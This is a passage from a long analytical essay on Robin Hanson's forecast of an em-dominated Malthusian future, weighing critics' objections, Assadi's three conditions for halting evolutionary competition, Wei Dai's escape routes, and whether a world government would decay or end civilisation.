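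If Hanson is right, comparing the em world with present-day life in a rich country is misleading, since present conditions cannot last on their own. This point helps his opponents at least as much as it helps him, because by his own account strong central control could prolong those conditions. Anyone who likes them therefore has a reason to want something like a singleton.

In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years after the essay, Hanson admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he predicts that our civilisation will soon peak and then fall, as Rome did, and that several more world cultures may rise and fall after it. The poverty at the end of the dream might therefore bring ordinary hunger and disease, long before anyone lives in a virtual palace.

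### Hanson's case for poor lives

*The Age of Em* is mainly a forecast, and Hanson claims less expertise about whether the world it describes would be good. In a *Financial Times* review that he quotes in *FT Reviews Age of Em*, Sarah O'Connor observes that he is "most tentative and brief" on some of the most profound questions. Still, he does not regard this future as a dystopia.

He points out that, unlike poor humans, poor ems would feel no hunger or physical exhaustion, and most of their jobs would be at least modestly interesting. Being poor would also hurt their pride less than it hurts ours, because nearly everyone they knew would be just as poor. Most would remember agreeing in advance to the purpose they were made for, and he expects them to be grateful to exist.

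Hanson again appeals to history, in which nearly all animals and people lived near subsistence, as about a billion people still do. He thinks we exaggerate when we call such lives hell, though he agrees that it is good to be rich. Caplan replies that middle-class parents would be horrified, not comforted, to hear that their child would live like most animals that ever existed. This is a good answer to anyone trying to reassure the parents. But Hanson's claim requires only that such lives be worth living, and a life can be worth living even if it is much worse than the parents' own.

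In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Hanson imagined trillions of ems, all with lives worth living, in addition to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and said that this sounded good to him. A critic named Stuart replied that he preferred better lives to more lives. He said he would accept a future without men, academics or anyone else like himself to avoid the Malthusian scenario.

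On the total view, a small change in the quality of each life can determine which future is better, as in the crowded world described at the start. The comparison is even more sensitive to such changes if we count years of experience rather than individuals, since each em may experience a thousand years for every human year.

Hanson asks readers who dislike the em world to consider it first from its inhabitants' point of view, including what they would criticise about us. But *Superintelligence 18*, another entry in the reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes him as saying that he cannot confidently call people wrong if they study the details and still disown such descendants.

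### Would anything but work survive?

Alexander accepts most of the forecast but thinks Hanson stops too early. If ems do well because someone has removed whatever got in the way of their work, competition should keep removing such obstacles. Hanson suggests that many productive ems might accept brain changes that reduce sexual desire. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he could do that today with a high enough dose of an antidepressant, and expects it to happen almost as soon as the age of em begins.

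He then considers stimulants. Their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, matter little to a mind with a saved backup and no body. A stimulant that acted only on the parts of the brain involved in concentration could make an em unable to daydream at work. He also expects "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, to become nearly universal once it takes only a line of code. An em that controlled its own stimulation would no longer need leisure, but he thinks one whose employer controlled it would be worse off than a slave.

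Alexander places a "masturbatory" economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, at the far end of this process. In it, algorithms run companies that make batteries for trucks, the trucks carry raw materials to other companies, and nobody wants anything except growth. He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and one full of heavily altered ems, a conclusion close to Bostrom's scenario of work without play.

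In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain does not seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help sustain relationships. These traits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thinks repairing and adapting them makes more sense than discarding them. He adds that Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and that we admire people like him.

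A small calculation shows how much this reply can establish. If an em's hardware costs c per hour, and the em works h hours a day and produces q units in each, then one unit of output costs

24c/(h × q)

Competition therefore favours the em with the largest h × q, its total daily output. Suppose an em that works 10 hours a day produces 100 units an hour, one that works 12 hours produces 90, and one that works 14 hours produces 75. Their daily totals are 1,000, 1,080 and 1,050. The 12-hour em can undercut both others, so competition stops lengthening the workday before ems work themselves to exhaustion, as Hanson says.

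However, competition also takes away the two hours of free time that separate the first em from the second. Ems keep breaks only if the breaks raise their total output, so they have no time that is purely their own. If a stimulant raised the 14-hour em's output from 75 units an hour to 85, its total would be 1,190, and competition would take away two more hours of free time.

A commenter on Hanson's post made much the same point. If someone modified an em to do the same work with 10 percent less processing power, its copies could take over an entire industry. The developers could charge 5 percent of the copies' wages for using their design, so many people would look for such improvements. The commenter saw no reason ems would keep any time for activities that nobody would pay for.

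Copying also weakens Hanson's example of breaks. His book cites research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 percent for each minute of rest, so an hour's work would need a break of about six minutes. But an employer could skip the break by replacing the tired em with a rested copy. When a reader of Caplan's post suggested switching ems off after every task, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers gradually learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. Breaks should therefore survive in jobs where a worker's recent memories are valuable, but not in jobs such as the surgeon's.

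Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. He claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era, which might last a year or two. That is reasonable while people can make only small changes to a copied brain. But the Malthusian future being compared with a singleton could last for millions of years, and over that time the reader's argument about small improvements seems stronger to me.

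A benevolent singleton could preserve some leisure with a modest loss of output. In the example, limiting every em to 10 hours of work a day would reduce output from 1,080 to 1,000, or by about 7 percent. If the number of ems fell in proportion, the rule would still be worthwhile on the total view as long as two more free hours made each life at least 8 percent better.

Part of the dispute is about values. Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to ems who are really happy working 18 hours a day. He objects anyway, because he cares about more than comfort and contentment, and he defends values he admits are "provincial and arbitrary". A strict hedonist would have to rank liberal wireheading, one of the things Alexander fears most, among the best outcomes.

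### Caplan's doubts about the ems

Caplan thinks Hanson assumes, without saying so, that ems are as human as we are. Caplan sees only biological humans as our descendants, believes almost everyone else does too, and notes that the book mostly ignores them. If he is right that ems don't count, their poverty doesn't matter, and Hanson has described a future in which real people live off enormous investments. Caplan hopes the age of em comes, though he considers it astronomically unlikely.

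He also suggests that employers could choose to copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. Much of Hanson's detail about em friendships and romance would then be wrong. Such people might be content with em life, so this objection weakens Hanson's view that em life would be varied more than his view that it would be valuable.

The objection about pain is more serious. Hanson argues that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it does not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit. Workers under Stalin could not, and fear of execution motivated even nuclear scientists. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, partly because a free worker at subsistence costs no more than a slave. Slavery would then save nothing on wages, but an employer could still gain if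 frightened ems worked harder. The ems' protection would then depend on law, or on having enough savings to quit and run slowly.

Finally, Caplan doubts that the human owners would keep their wealth. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it, the risk per human year would be around 40 percent. That figure assumes about 100 em generations per human year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and had careers lasting a century, as Hanson expects, there would be about ten generations a year, and the risk would be about 5 percent. Hanson hopes that retired ems, who like the humans would be slow and hold savings, would defend the same property laws.

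### Wanting to live

Hanson expects most uploads to value life even when it is hard or short. Several readers on LessWrong doubted that valuing their lives shows those lives to be good. One recalled experiments in which mice sought out painful brain stimulation. Another knew people who considered their own lives not worth living but stayed alive to make the world better. Employers also choose which uploads to copy, so an upload's wish to keep working may show only that the wish was useful to the employer.

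An em's wish to live also makes deletion harder to defend. Hanson suggests that if an em becomes depressed or lovesick, its team may go back to a copy saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure it, even though the unhappy em may very much want to live. One reader feared that ems would disappear in vast numbers whenever their skills became slightly obsolete, and that a recession would do to them what a bad harvest did to farmers.

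Hanson answers that how much ems fear ending depends on how they see it. An em about to end a spur would ask whether it wanted to remember the last few hours, not whether it should die. This is fairly convincing for a spur that has existed for an hour and has a nearly identical twin, but much less so for an em with decades of memories that no other copy shares. If the wish to live is evidence that a life is worth living, as Hanson suggests in defending em life, that wish should also count against deleting the em.

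Alexander notes that the philosophical answer may make little difference to what happens, because people who do not mind ending will volunteer for the short jobs and their copies will fill the economy. Their consent might make the arrangement fair to them, but it does not mean that the hours they lived were good.

### What poor people report

Surveys of poor people provide some evidence about whether life near subsistence has to be miserable. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked as prostitutes in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, they rated their satisfaction with life as a whole slightly negative but their satisfaction with particular parts of it positive, according to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *How can the slumdwellers, prostitutes and homeless people of the poorest place on Earth be happy?* (2012).

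These results count against the idea that extreme poverty makes every part of life wretched, but they hardly show that the poor are happy. The sample is small and comes from one city. A slightly negative rating does not mean a life is worse than nothing, because people can be dissatisfied with a life they are still glad to have. The scale's midpoint separates satisfaction from dissatisfaction, and nobody knows where on the scale a life stops being worth living.

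Poor people seem to think that money matters. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses answers to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, to reject the romantic view that people with very little enjoy life just as much as others.

More income does not always raise reported happiness, however. In *The Price Of Glee In China* (2016), Alexander describes fifteen years of rapid growth during which reported happiness did not rise. A Brookings Institution analysis of five data series concluded that the Chinese became less happy during the boom, and the poorest seem to have fared worst. One possible explanation is that people compare themselves with neighbours who are getting richer faster. If so, Hanson may be right that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone shares it. But the boom also changed where people lived and worked, so the Chinese figures cannot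 isolate the effect of comparison.

None of this evidence transfers easily to ems. Unlike the people in Calcutta, ems would have food, shelter and safety, but they would also be copies of a thousand hand-picked workaholics, and some would be made for only an afternoon's work. Removing hunger and disease should make an em's life better than the lives of the people in Calcutta, while removing free time could make it worse, and we cannot tell from the surveys which effect would be larger.

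Asking the ems would not settle the question either. Survey answers are informative only if they depend on how people's lives are going, and an employer who could adjust an em's mood could also adjust its answers.

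## Whether competition can be stopped

Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the spread of farming as his main historical example of competition producing an outcome that nobody chose. Twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming gets more food out of the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and over thousands of years farming replaced foraging almost everywhere.

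Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they replaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. A band that foresaw the damage could have refused to farm, but it would probably have lost its land to one that farmed. Only an agreement across whole continents could have prevented the change, and Stone Age people had no way to make one.

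Assadi claims only that this is a plausible reading of the evidence, and foragers left no written records that could confirm it. The example also leaves open whether the outcome was worse. If a region fed 1 million foragers at welfare 10, and farming let it feed 50 million people at welfare 5, farming halved average welfare but multiplied total welfare by 25. Farming also eventually led to cities, writing and medicine, which no forager could have foreseen. But if Assadi's reading is right, people can lose a way of life they prefer even when each of them acts sensibly.

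Rich countries keep many habits that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that these habits survive partly because technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate them. A practice that gives its adopters an edge of 1 percent a year takes about 920 years to spread from 1 percent of the world to 99 percent, and by then the technology that made it useful is usually gone. If invention one day runs out, selection will have enough time to eliminate disadvantageous habits, and no new technology will overturn the result.

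### Three ways to stop it

Assadi thinks that any one of three conditions could keep competition from deciding the future:

- a world government bans practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want
- independent powers coordinate closely enough to do the same without a government
- defence becomes so much easier than attack that each community can ignore its rivals

If none of the three holds, he sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future. The probability of such a future is therefore at least

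P(no government) × P(no coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed.

Assadi's paper gives no probability for any of the conditions. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he multiplied his guesses and got something like one tenth, but he didn't give the separate guesses. Three failures with a probability of about 0.46 each would produce that figure.

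The paper concludes that one would need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future, but the formula requires less confidence than this suggests. Someone who gives each safeguard a 78 percent chance of working when the others fail gets a lower bound of about 1 percent. But the failures are probably correlated, since states too suspicious to accept a common government may also be too suspicious to keep a demanding treaty. If the failure of the first safeguard raises the chance that the second fails from 22 to 60 percent, the bound nearly triples.

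The true probability could also be much higher than the bound, because a safeguard might exist but fail. A world government might ignore the problem, or rule for a million years and then break up while most of the future is still ahead.

Bostrom thought that only a singleton could avoid the worst evolutionary outcomes. He used "singleton" broadly enough to cover Assadi's first condition and most versions of the second, so he and Assadi differ mainly over defence. In a mailing-list message of May 2002, Wei Dai had listed similar possibilities for the world after superintelligent machines arrive: a single machine in charge, a "happy family" of machines friendly to one another, violent competition, or competition that stays peaceful because defence is much easier than attack. He had seen no convincing argument that any of these was more likely than the others.

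### Where a world government might come from

Long-run trends offer evidence both for and against the idea that competition can be stopped. Life has formed larger and larger groups, from single cells to bodies, colonies and packs, and from human bands to cities, empires and a few superpowers. If this trend continues, it ends in a world government. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and so far there have always been many competitors.

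States might gradually and voluntarily hand over power. Today's international bodies have little force of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi pointed to the United States, whose founders peacefully replaced a weak confederation with a stronger federal government. The example is only partly reassuring, because the country later fought a civil war over whether its states could leave.

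A world government might also come from a movement that nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would have looked at the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent and gave it a vast empire. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. But Britain's output rose only about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a relative gain of more than a hundredfold.

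Even a country that rich might not be able to conquer the others. North Korea's economy is about one twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul would expose an attacker to enormous losses. Reliable missile defense could change this without making anyone richer, so conquest depends on military technology as well as growth. Growth might also speed up in several countries at once.

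### Agreement without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or enforces property rights. Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, found communities that had preserved shared resources without either. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves.

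Alanya worked partly because cheating was easy to see. A fisher who found another boat in his spot knew at once who had broken the rules and had a strong reason to object. If someone secretly copied a million minds on a private computer, the neighbours might never know, and if he did it around another star, they might not find out for decades. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is closer to what would be necessary, but it required countries to change a few products, not to give up growing.

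The political scientist James Fearon explains why even rational rivals may fail to agree. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and both think the first has a 60 percent chance of winning. War is worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. They may fight anyway if they have different information about who would win. The United States, for example, could not easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing how to destroy them. They may also fight because promises are hard to enforce. Once the first state holds 60 percent of the territory, it may be strong enough to break its promise and demand the rest.

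Assadi lists inventions that might help with both problems. Cryptography could let a state prove one fact about its forces while keeping everything else secret, and reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. States could hand large deposits to a neutral party and lose them if they broke a treaty. They might also build robots together to enforce the treaty.

A 2015 contest shows how the robots could go wrong. Programmers had to write software for checking whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers but secretly pass fakes. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it analysed. Stricter programming languages might have blocked the trick, but two hostile states would still need to agree that the code did what it appeared to do.

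Wealth might make agreement easier too. A second billion dollars improves a billionaire's life less than a second thousand improves the life of someone with a thousand, so rich people have less reason to risk everything in a fight. This argument would no longer apply in a Malthusian future, where most people have very little, so if wealth does help rivals agree, agreement would be easier to reach before then.

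### Safety behind strong defences

Some foragers survived into modern times because farmers could not reach them. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life for thousands of years because few ships could cross the sea around them. If future technology gave every community a barrier like that, each could live as inefficiently as it liked.

Nobody knows whether space would favour defenders or attackers. Defenders could see an attack coming from far away, but a small, very fast projectile could wreck a planet, and it could come from any direction. The expansion of the universe will put distant groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but only after tens of billions of years.

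Strong defences would also fail to stop two kinds of competition. Hanson's race for empty stars could continue without violence, as Assadi agreed in the interview with Hear This Idea. Members of a secure community could also still try to outbreed or outwork one another. Each community would need its own way to prevent this, which might amount to a small singleton.

Assadi is more hopeful about promoting coordination than about promoting a world government, because better treaties would reduce the risk of war even if they did nothing about evolution, whereas a world government could become a permanent tyranny. He also sees a reason to doubt that any such effort would succeed. People who fear an evolutionary future often believe that competition shapes history more than decisions do, and if they are right, deciding to stop competition may not achieve much.

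### Which of Wei Dai's escapes are singletons?

In 2009, Wei Dai responded to Hanson's forecast with a list of six ways to avoid subsistence. He argued only that Hanson was too confident that future people would be poor, without predicting that they would be rich. His list is another test of whether there is an alternative to both a singleton and a Malthusian future. The first item was explicitly a singleton, and some of the others would need one to last.

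Strong defences, the second item, let a nation limit its own population but not anyone else's. Suppose ten nations have equal resources in the earlier model, with a = 0.5. Nine hold income at three times subsistence, and one lets its population grow until income falls to subsistence. That nation then has nine times as many people as each of the others, so half the world's people live at subsistence. If a second nation does the same, the share rises to 69 percent. Hanson was therefore right that strong defences would do little for the typical person unless nearly every nation also chose to limit its population.

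One reader suggested that the careful nations might also limit their neighbours' populations by threatening them with nuclear weapons. This could work, but imposing a population rule on the whole world by force would effectively create a singleton.

In the next item, nations that spend on machines outcompete nations that spend on children, so no ruler is needed. Hanson dismissed this argument by telling Dai to learn more about the economics of growth. A more specific difficulty is that it relies on a clear difference between people and machines. If ems do the work, a new worker is a new machine, and the nation with the best mix of people and machines might be the one with the most copies of ems.

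Unlimited growth doesn't require a singleton either, only laws of physics that allow it. Hanson had once written that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. Some readers hoped that people could create new universes. Hanson answered that this would not help unless enormous numbers of people could also move into them. Yudkowsky thought it would help if creating and entering a universe took few resources compared with what it contained, because people could then repeatedly get back more than they put in.

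Dai's fifth escape relies on ideas that distract people from having children. Evolution favours anyone who can resist a given distraction, so Dai imagined rich altruists inventing new ones faster than people could adapt. Critics pointed to the Anabaptists, who still have large families despite living in modern America. If a resistant group starts as one person in 10,000 and doubles every 20 years while everyone else's numbers stay constant, it will outnumber them in about 270 years. A plan to distract people would therefore have to reach every group on Earth and never stop, which would again make the altruists something like a world government.

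However, large families are not enough to make a group grow. If each couple raises four children but only 45 percent of them keep their parents' habits, the group shrinks by a tenth every generation. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi recommended a demographic paper arguing that the inheritance of high fertility does not guarantee long-term growth. Most Amish children have stayed Amish so far, but a few generations are weak evidence about the next thousand. This escape may work better for ordinary humans than its critics thought, but it offers little protection against minds that can copy themselves within hours.

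In the final item, regular disasters keep incomes up by killing people. This requires no ruler, but as a reader noted, it keeps much of what made the Malthusian future terrible.

In the discussion, Dai also suggested a more modest kind of singleton, which could take power, limit human fertility by genetic engineering, and then fall. People would probably evolve around the limit in time, but another singleton could arise and reset it. Another reader compared population control to the way a body controls its cells. Mutations keep producing cells that divide without limit, and the immune system kills most of them. Similarly, a society might never need a perfect control if it added new ones faster than people evolved around them.

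Looking back at his list years later, Dai was less hopeful and wrote that most of the scenarios that are neither Malthusian nor singletons "aren't actually that plausible or attractive".

### What states and plankton can tell us

Dai made that remark in an online exchange with Richard Ngo and others about whether a single power must win in the end. One participant thought people had asserted this more often than they had shown it, and noted that arrangements with many powers have lasted a long time among both states and plankton. Another answered that we can learn little from examples far from the technological frontier about a world with machines as capable as humans. History contains orders with one dominant power and orders with many, and each seemed stable until something disrupted it, often suddenly.

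The modern system of states is usually dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, so it has lasted almost four centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to extrapolate from an unbroken record, puts the chance that something which has survived n periods will survive m more at

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With n = 4, the system has a 56 percent chance of lasting another four centuries, but only about a 5 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years and a 0.05 percent chance of lasting another million. The rule doesn't account for politics or technology, but it shows that even someone who takes the record of states at face value should not expect the system to last into the far future.

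Plankton have competed for much longer without a winner, which suggests that a world of many powers can last. But they multiply until food, light or predators stop them, which is what people fear would happen in such a world.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Competition might also produce something close to a singleton by itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that selection among ems would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

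A rule from biology helps explain why. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, evolution favours a sacrifice for a relative when

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the one who makes it, B the benefit to the relative, and r how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Exact copies have an r of 1, so any sacrifice that helps the group more than it hurts the individual can spread. The demand for spurs, the copies made for short tasks, would favour the same trait.

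Shulman saw an opportunity in this, but also a danger that superorganisms could override human values. Unlike a human monarch, a superorganism could fill every post with copies that share its aims, and those aims would have been selected for competitive success, with no particular regard for anyone else's welfare.

Ems could also make global coordination easier. If nearly all ems were copies of about a thousand people, as Hanson expects, a thousand parties might be able to agree where billions of individuals could not. Copies of one trusted em could inspect everyone's computers without any one of them being tempted to betray the rest. But identical inspectors share the same weaknesses. If each of ten unrelated inspectors has a 10 percent chance of being corruptible, the chance that all ten are corruptible is one in ten billion. For ten exact copies, it is still about 10 percent.

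Some writers expect advanced machines to coordinate even better than copies of humans, because they could read one another's code and make binding promises. Assadi doubts this because, if future machines resemble larger versions of today's neural networks, they may find their own workings as hard to read and change as we find our brains. Closely related copies would have less need to read one another, because they would start with the same aims. But copies with different experiences can come to want different things, so a superorganism would have to keep its members from competing.

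If superorganisms emerge and one of them wins, the result is a singleton, but competition will have selected its values. Dai's "happy family" is a gentler version of a superorganism. He thought its members might be friendly because they had all reached the same goals, or because they descended from one ancestor who had built in loyalty to kin. Such a family would be no more benevolent to outsiders than that ancestor was, and it would have the same advantage in a fight as any other superorganism.

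### If competition never ends

If none of the safeguards appears and no group wins, the best hope left is the plan Shulman and Christiano described, in which altruists compete as hard as everyone else and pursue their real goals later. Assadi treats this plan as a case of defensive advantage, because it works only if the altruists are eventually safe from their rivals. For a more sceptical view, he refers to *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering.

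Dai also has doubts about the plan, because he thinks it quite plausible that passing on something as complicated as concern for humans takes enough resources to put its carriers at a fatal disadvantage. Shulman's estimate that such an instruction would slow a probe by one part in a trillion includes only the resources needed to store it. Making sure that every new generation of minds understands the instruction and still wants to follow it could take more, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

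Dai also worries about suffering. A Malthusian future could contain astronomical numbers of minds with almost nothing to spare beyond survival and reproduction, and their lives might be worse than not existing. On the total view, 200 million people at welfare 100 would cancel out the earlier crowded world at −0.1, but a competitive world might not have the surplus to support them. For negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters, no number of happy people would be enough.

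In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi guessed that an evolutionary future would probably be better than nothing, and that we should try to improve on it if we can do so without extreme risks. He thinks the answer depends partly on what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what one wants, there is some reason for optimism, because creatures tend to evolve desires they can often satisfy in the environment that shaped them. But animals also feel hunger and fear because those feelings keep them alive, and a creature can often satisfy a desire and still be miserable most of the time.

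A singleton could in principle abolish such suffering everywhere, which no single competitor could do, though a cruel one could also spread it everywhere.

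## Hanson's case against world government

Hanson's objections to a world government would hold even if it were not cruel. He worries that it might decay, decide to end civilisation, forbid anyone to leave the solar system, or pursue a bad goal effectively. He made these points in separate blog posts over several years, and some are hard to reconcile, since a government that decays is unlikely to stop settlers from leaving for half a billion years.

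Hanson expects a world government eventually, partly because people seem so eager to decide their future together. In *Will World Government Rot?*, posted by 2023, he points out that parts of one already exist. National policies on pandemics, finance, schools, aviation and nuclear power have grown more alike, probably because the officials who make them belong to one international community and hesitate to depart from its consensus. Norms like these could become a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense without anyone founding a government.

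Hanson accepts the usual arguments for world government. A larger government can prevent wars between its members, open wider markets, and pay for things that help everyone, such as limiting climate change. He also accepts the usual objections. Very different peoples find it hard to agree and may rebel, politicians who face no outside threat can fight over the spoils, and a serious mistake affects the whole planet at once. He wants to add decay to these objections.

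### Would it decay?

Some systems, such as the biosphere or an industry with many firms, seem to keep improving. Others, such as animals, single firms, empires, legal codes and large computer programs, grow for a while and then decay. Hanson asks which kind a world government would be.

A system can improve even though all its parts decay, as long as something replaces the worn-out ones. Suppose every organisation loses 1 percent of its effectiveness each year, and a fresh rival replaces it once it has lost half, after about 69 years. A group of such organisations of all ages would together average about 72 percent of full effectiveness forever. A single organisation with no rivals would be down to 37 percent after one century and below 1 percent after five centuries.

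Software provides the clearest mechanism for decay. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, they make parts that once worked separately depend on one another. Later changes then take more work, so programmers make fewer of them. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs to check if any part can affect any other, but 495 if the parts form ten groups of ten and each group affects the others only as a whole. Reorganising a program can restore its flexibility for a time, but owners eventually replace almost all large programs with new ones written from scratch.

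However, organizations can replace their old systems without a rival forcing them to. A company can build a new payroll system while the old one still runs, and then switch. A world government could likewise test a replacement for one of its agencies in a single region. Replacing the whole constitution would be harder, because the officials who had to approve the change might lose their jobs.

Hanson's main legal example is a successful reform. Legal codes tend to become more complicated and harder to change, but the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified in the sixth century. Napoleon later adapted the result, and European conquests spread it across the world. Justinian's reform suggests that a central power can sometimes undo this kind of decay, though few emperors tried anything like it.

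Hanson's conclusion that "individual firms rot" is stronger than the evidence supports. He cites Daepp and colleagues (2015). *The mortality of companies* found that a North American public company's chance of disappearing in a given year does not depend on its age, as one would expect if companies did not age. Hanson relies instead on a 2020 study by Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi, which found that older firms grow more slowly. But slow growth may only mean that a firm has already won most of the customers it can get.

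Firms could decay with age even if their overall death rate stays constant. Suppose half of new firms have a 20 percent chance of failing each year and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The average failure rate starts at 12.5 percent and falls to about 7 percent after ten years, because most of the weaker firms have already failed. If the average stays constant, the surviving firms may be getting worse with age. The data are consistent with both decay and no decay, so they are weak evidence for or against Hanson's view.

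Concentrated industries are a closer comparison, since a world government would have no competitors. Hanson says that innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry, citing Peneder and Woerter (2014) and Delbono and Lambertini (2020). Both studies' titles include "inverted U", which refers to the idea that innovation is highest at a middling level of competition. A monopolist risks little by not innovating, while a firm with hundreds of rivals may see them copy its invention before it has earned anything. This counts against both a single government and unlimited competition.

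Empires matter most to the argument because they are the only governments among Hanson's examples. In December 2023 he updated his post with a study by Scheffer and colleagues, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which analysed how long hundreds of premodern states survived. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off, so premodern states seem to have aged, but not indefinitely.

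Nearly all of these states had neighbours, so the result is hard to apply to a singleton. A state may fall without decaying because a neighbour has grown stronger, and a world government would be safe from that. But neighbours also give rulers a reason to repair a failing army or tax system, which might otherwise lose them the next war. A government without rivals might therefore decay further than any empire did and still survive. Hanson's examples give more reason to expect long stagnation than collapse.

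Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a better comparison, though it was never completely cut off. For more than two centuries it had little contact with other countries and was mostly at peace. The regime fell only after American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far its weapons had fallen behind. A world government could fall just as far behind what was possible, and there would be no outside power to reveal it.

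Hanson ends his post by asking, among other things, whether a world government could avoid decay by staying simple and modular. One reader suggested a central body that deals with threats to the whole planet, guarantees human rights, and leaves almost everything else to smaller units that can fail separately. Bostrom's subtle enforcer would be a government of this kind.

### Could it choose to end civilisation?

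Hanson compares the risk of collective suicide under a world government to the risk of suicide for one person. Suppose your mood changes every month and you die in any month when it turns suicidal. To reach the age of 83, you need about a thousand safe months in a row. A government's mood changes too, and a world government with the power to kill everyone could do so in a single sufficiently bad mood. To last for trillions of years, a civilisation would have to survive an enormous number of moods.

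If the chance of a fatal decision in each period is h, the chance of surviving n periods is

(1 − h)^n

One reader applied the suicide rate for individuals, about 13.4 per 100,000 a year, to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million.

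There is no good way to estimate the risk of collective suicide under a world government. Readers pointed out that most historical mass suicides followed a lost battle, when people preferred death to capture, and a world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to. The closest example to what Hanson fears may be the Xhosa of southern Africa, many of whom killed their cattle in the 1850s because of a prophecy and then starved. Even then, a minority refused to take part.

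Institutions can also slow decisions. A reader noted that in the United States a new public mood has to last about four years before it controls Congress. Suppose the mood is suicidal in one year out of a hundred. If the years are independent, the chance of four suicidal years in a row is one in 100 million. But moods persist, and if each suicidal year has an even chance of leading to another, the chance is about one in 800. Delay therefore protects people much better against a panic than against a lasting ideology.

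The risk may also fall over time. At a constant 1 percent a century, a civilisation has a 37 percent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. Hanson's argument would not apply to a singleton that became steadily more stable, though a bad singleton that did the same would become permanent.

Whether several governments would be safer than one depends on how much each can destroy. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1 percent chance per century of turning suicidal. If each can destroy only itself, the chance that all ten do so in the same century is one in 10^20, and survivors can resettle any empty territory. But if any one of them can destroy everyone, the risk per century is almost 10 percent, about ten times the risk from a single government.

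Several readers thought nuclear weapons had already put us in the more dangerous position, and that a world government would reduce the risk by disarming the rival states. However, Hanson does not think even a full-scale nuclear war would permanently end civilisation. One contributor argued that killing everyone would take detailed monitoring and control, which a world government would be well placed to acquire. Hanson's argument is therefore fairly weak for rival powers that could each wipe out humanity, and much stronger for civilisations around distant stars that could not easily destroy one another.

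*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reaches a conclusion similar to Hanson's. Bostrom has compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He proposed a stronger global government as protection. The essay argues that such a government would probably increase the total risk of catastrophe, even if the urn contains a black ball.

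### Would it forbid people to leave?

The universe has about 10^24 planets, and we see no sign that life on any of them has grown into a civilisation visible from far away. Hanson calls whatever prevents this the "great filter". In *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post from the mid-2020s, he guesses that a substantial part of the filter still lies ahead of us, and that it consists mainly of the risk of a stable, restrictive world government. He considers four ways our future could go:

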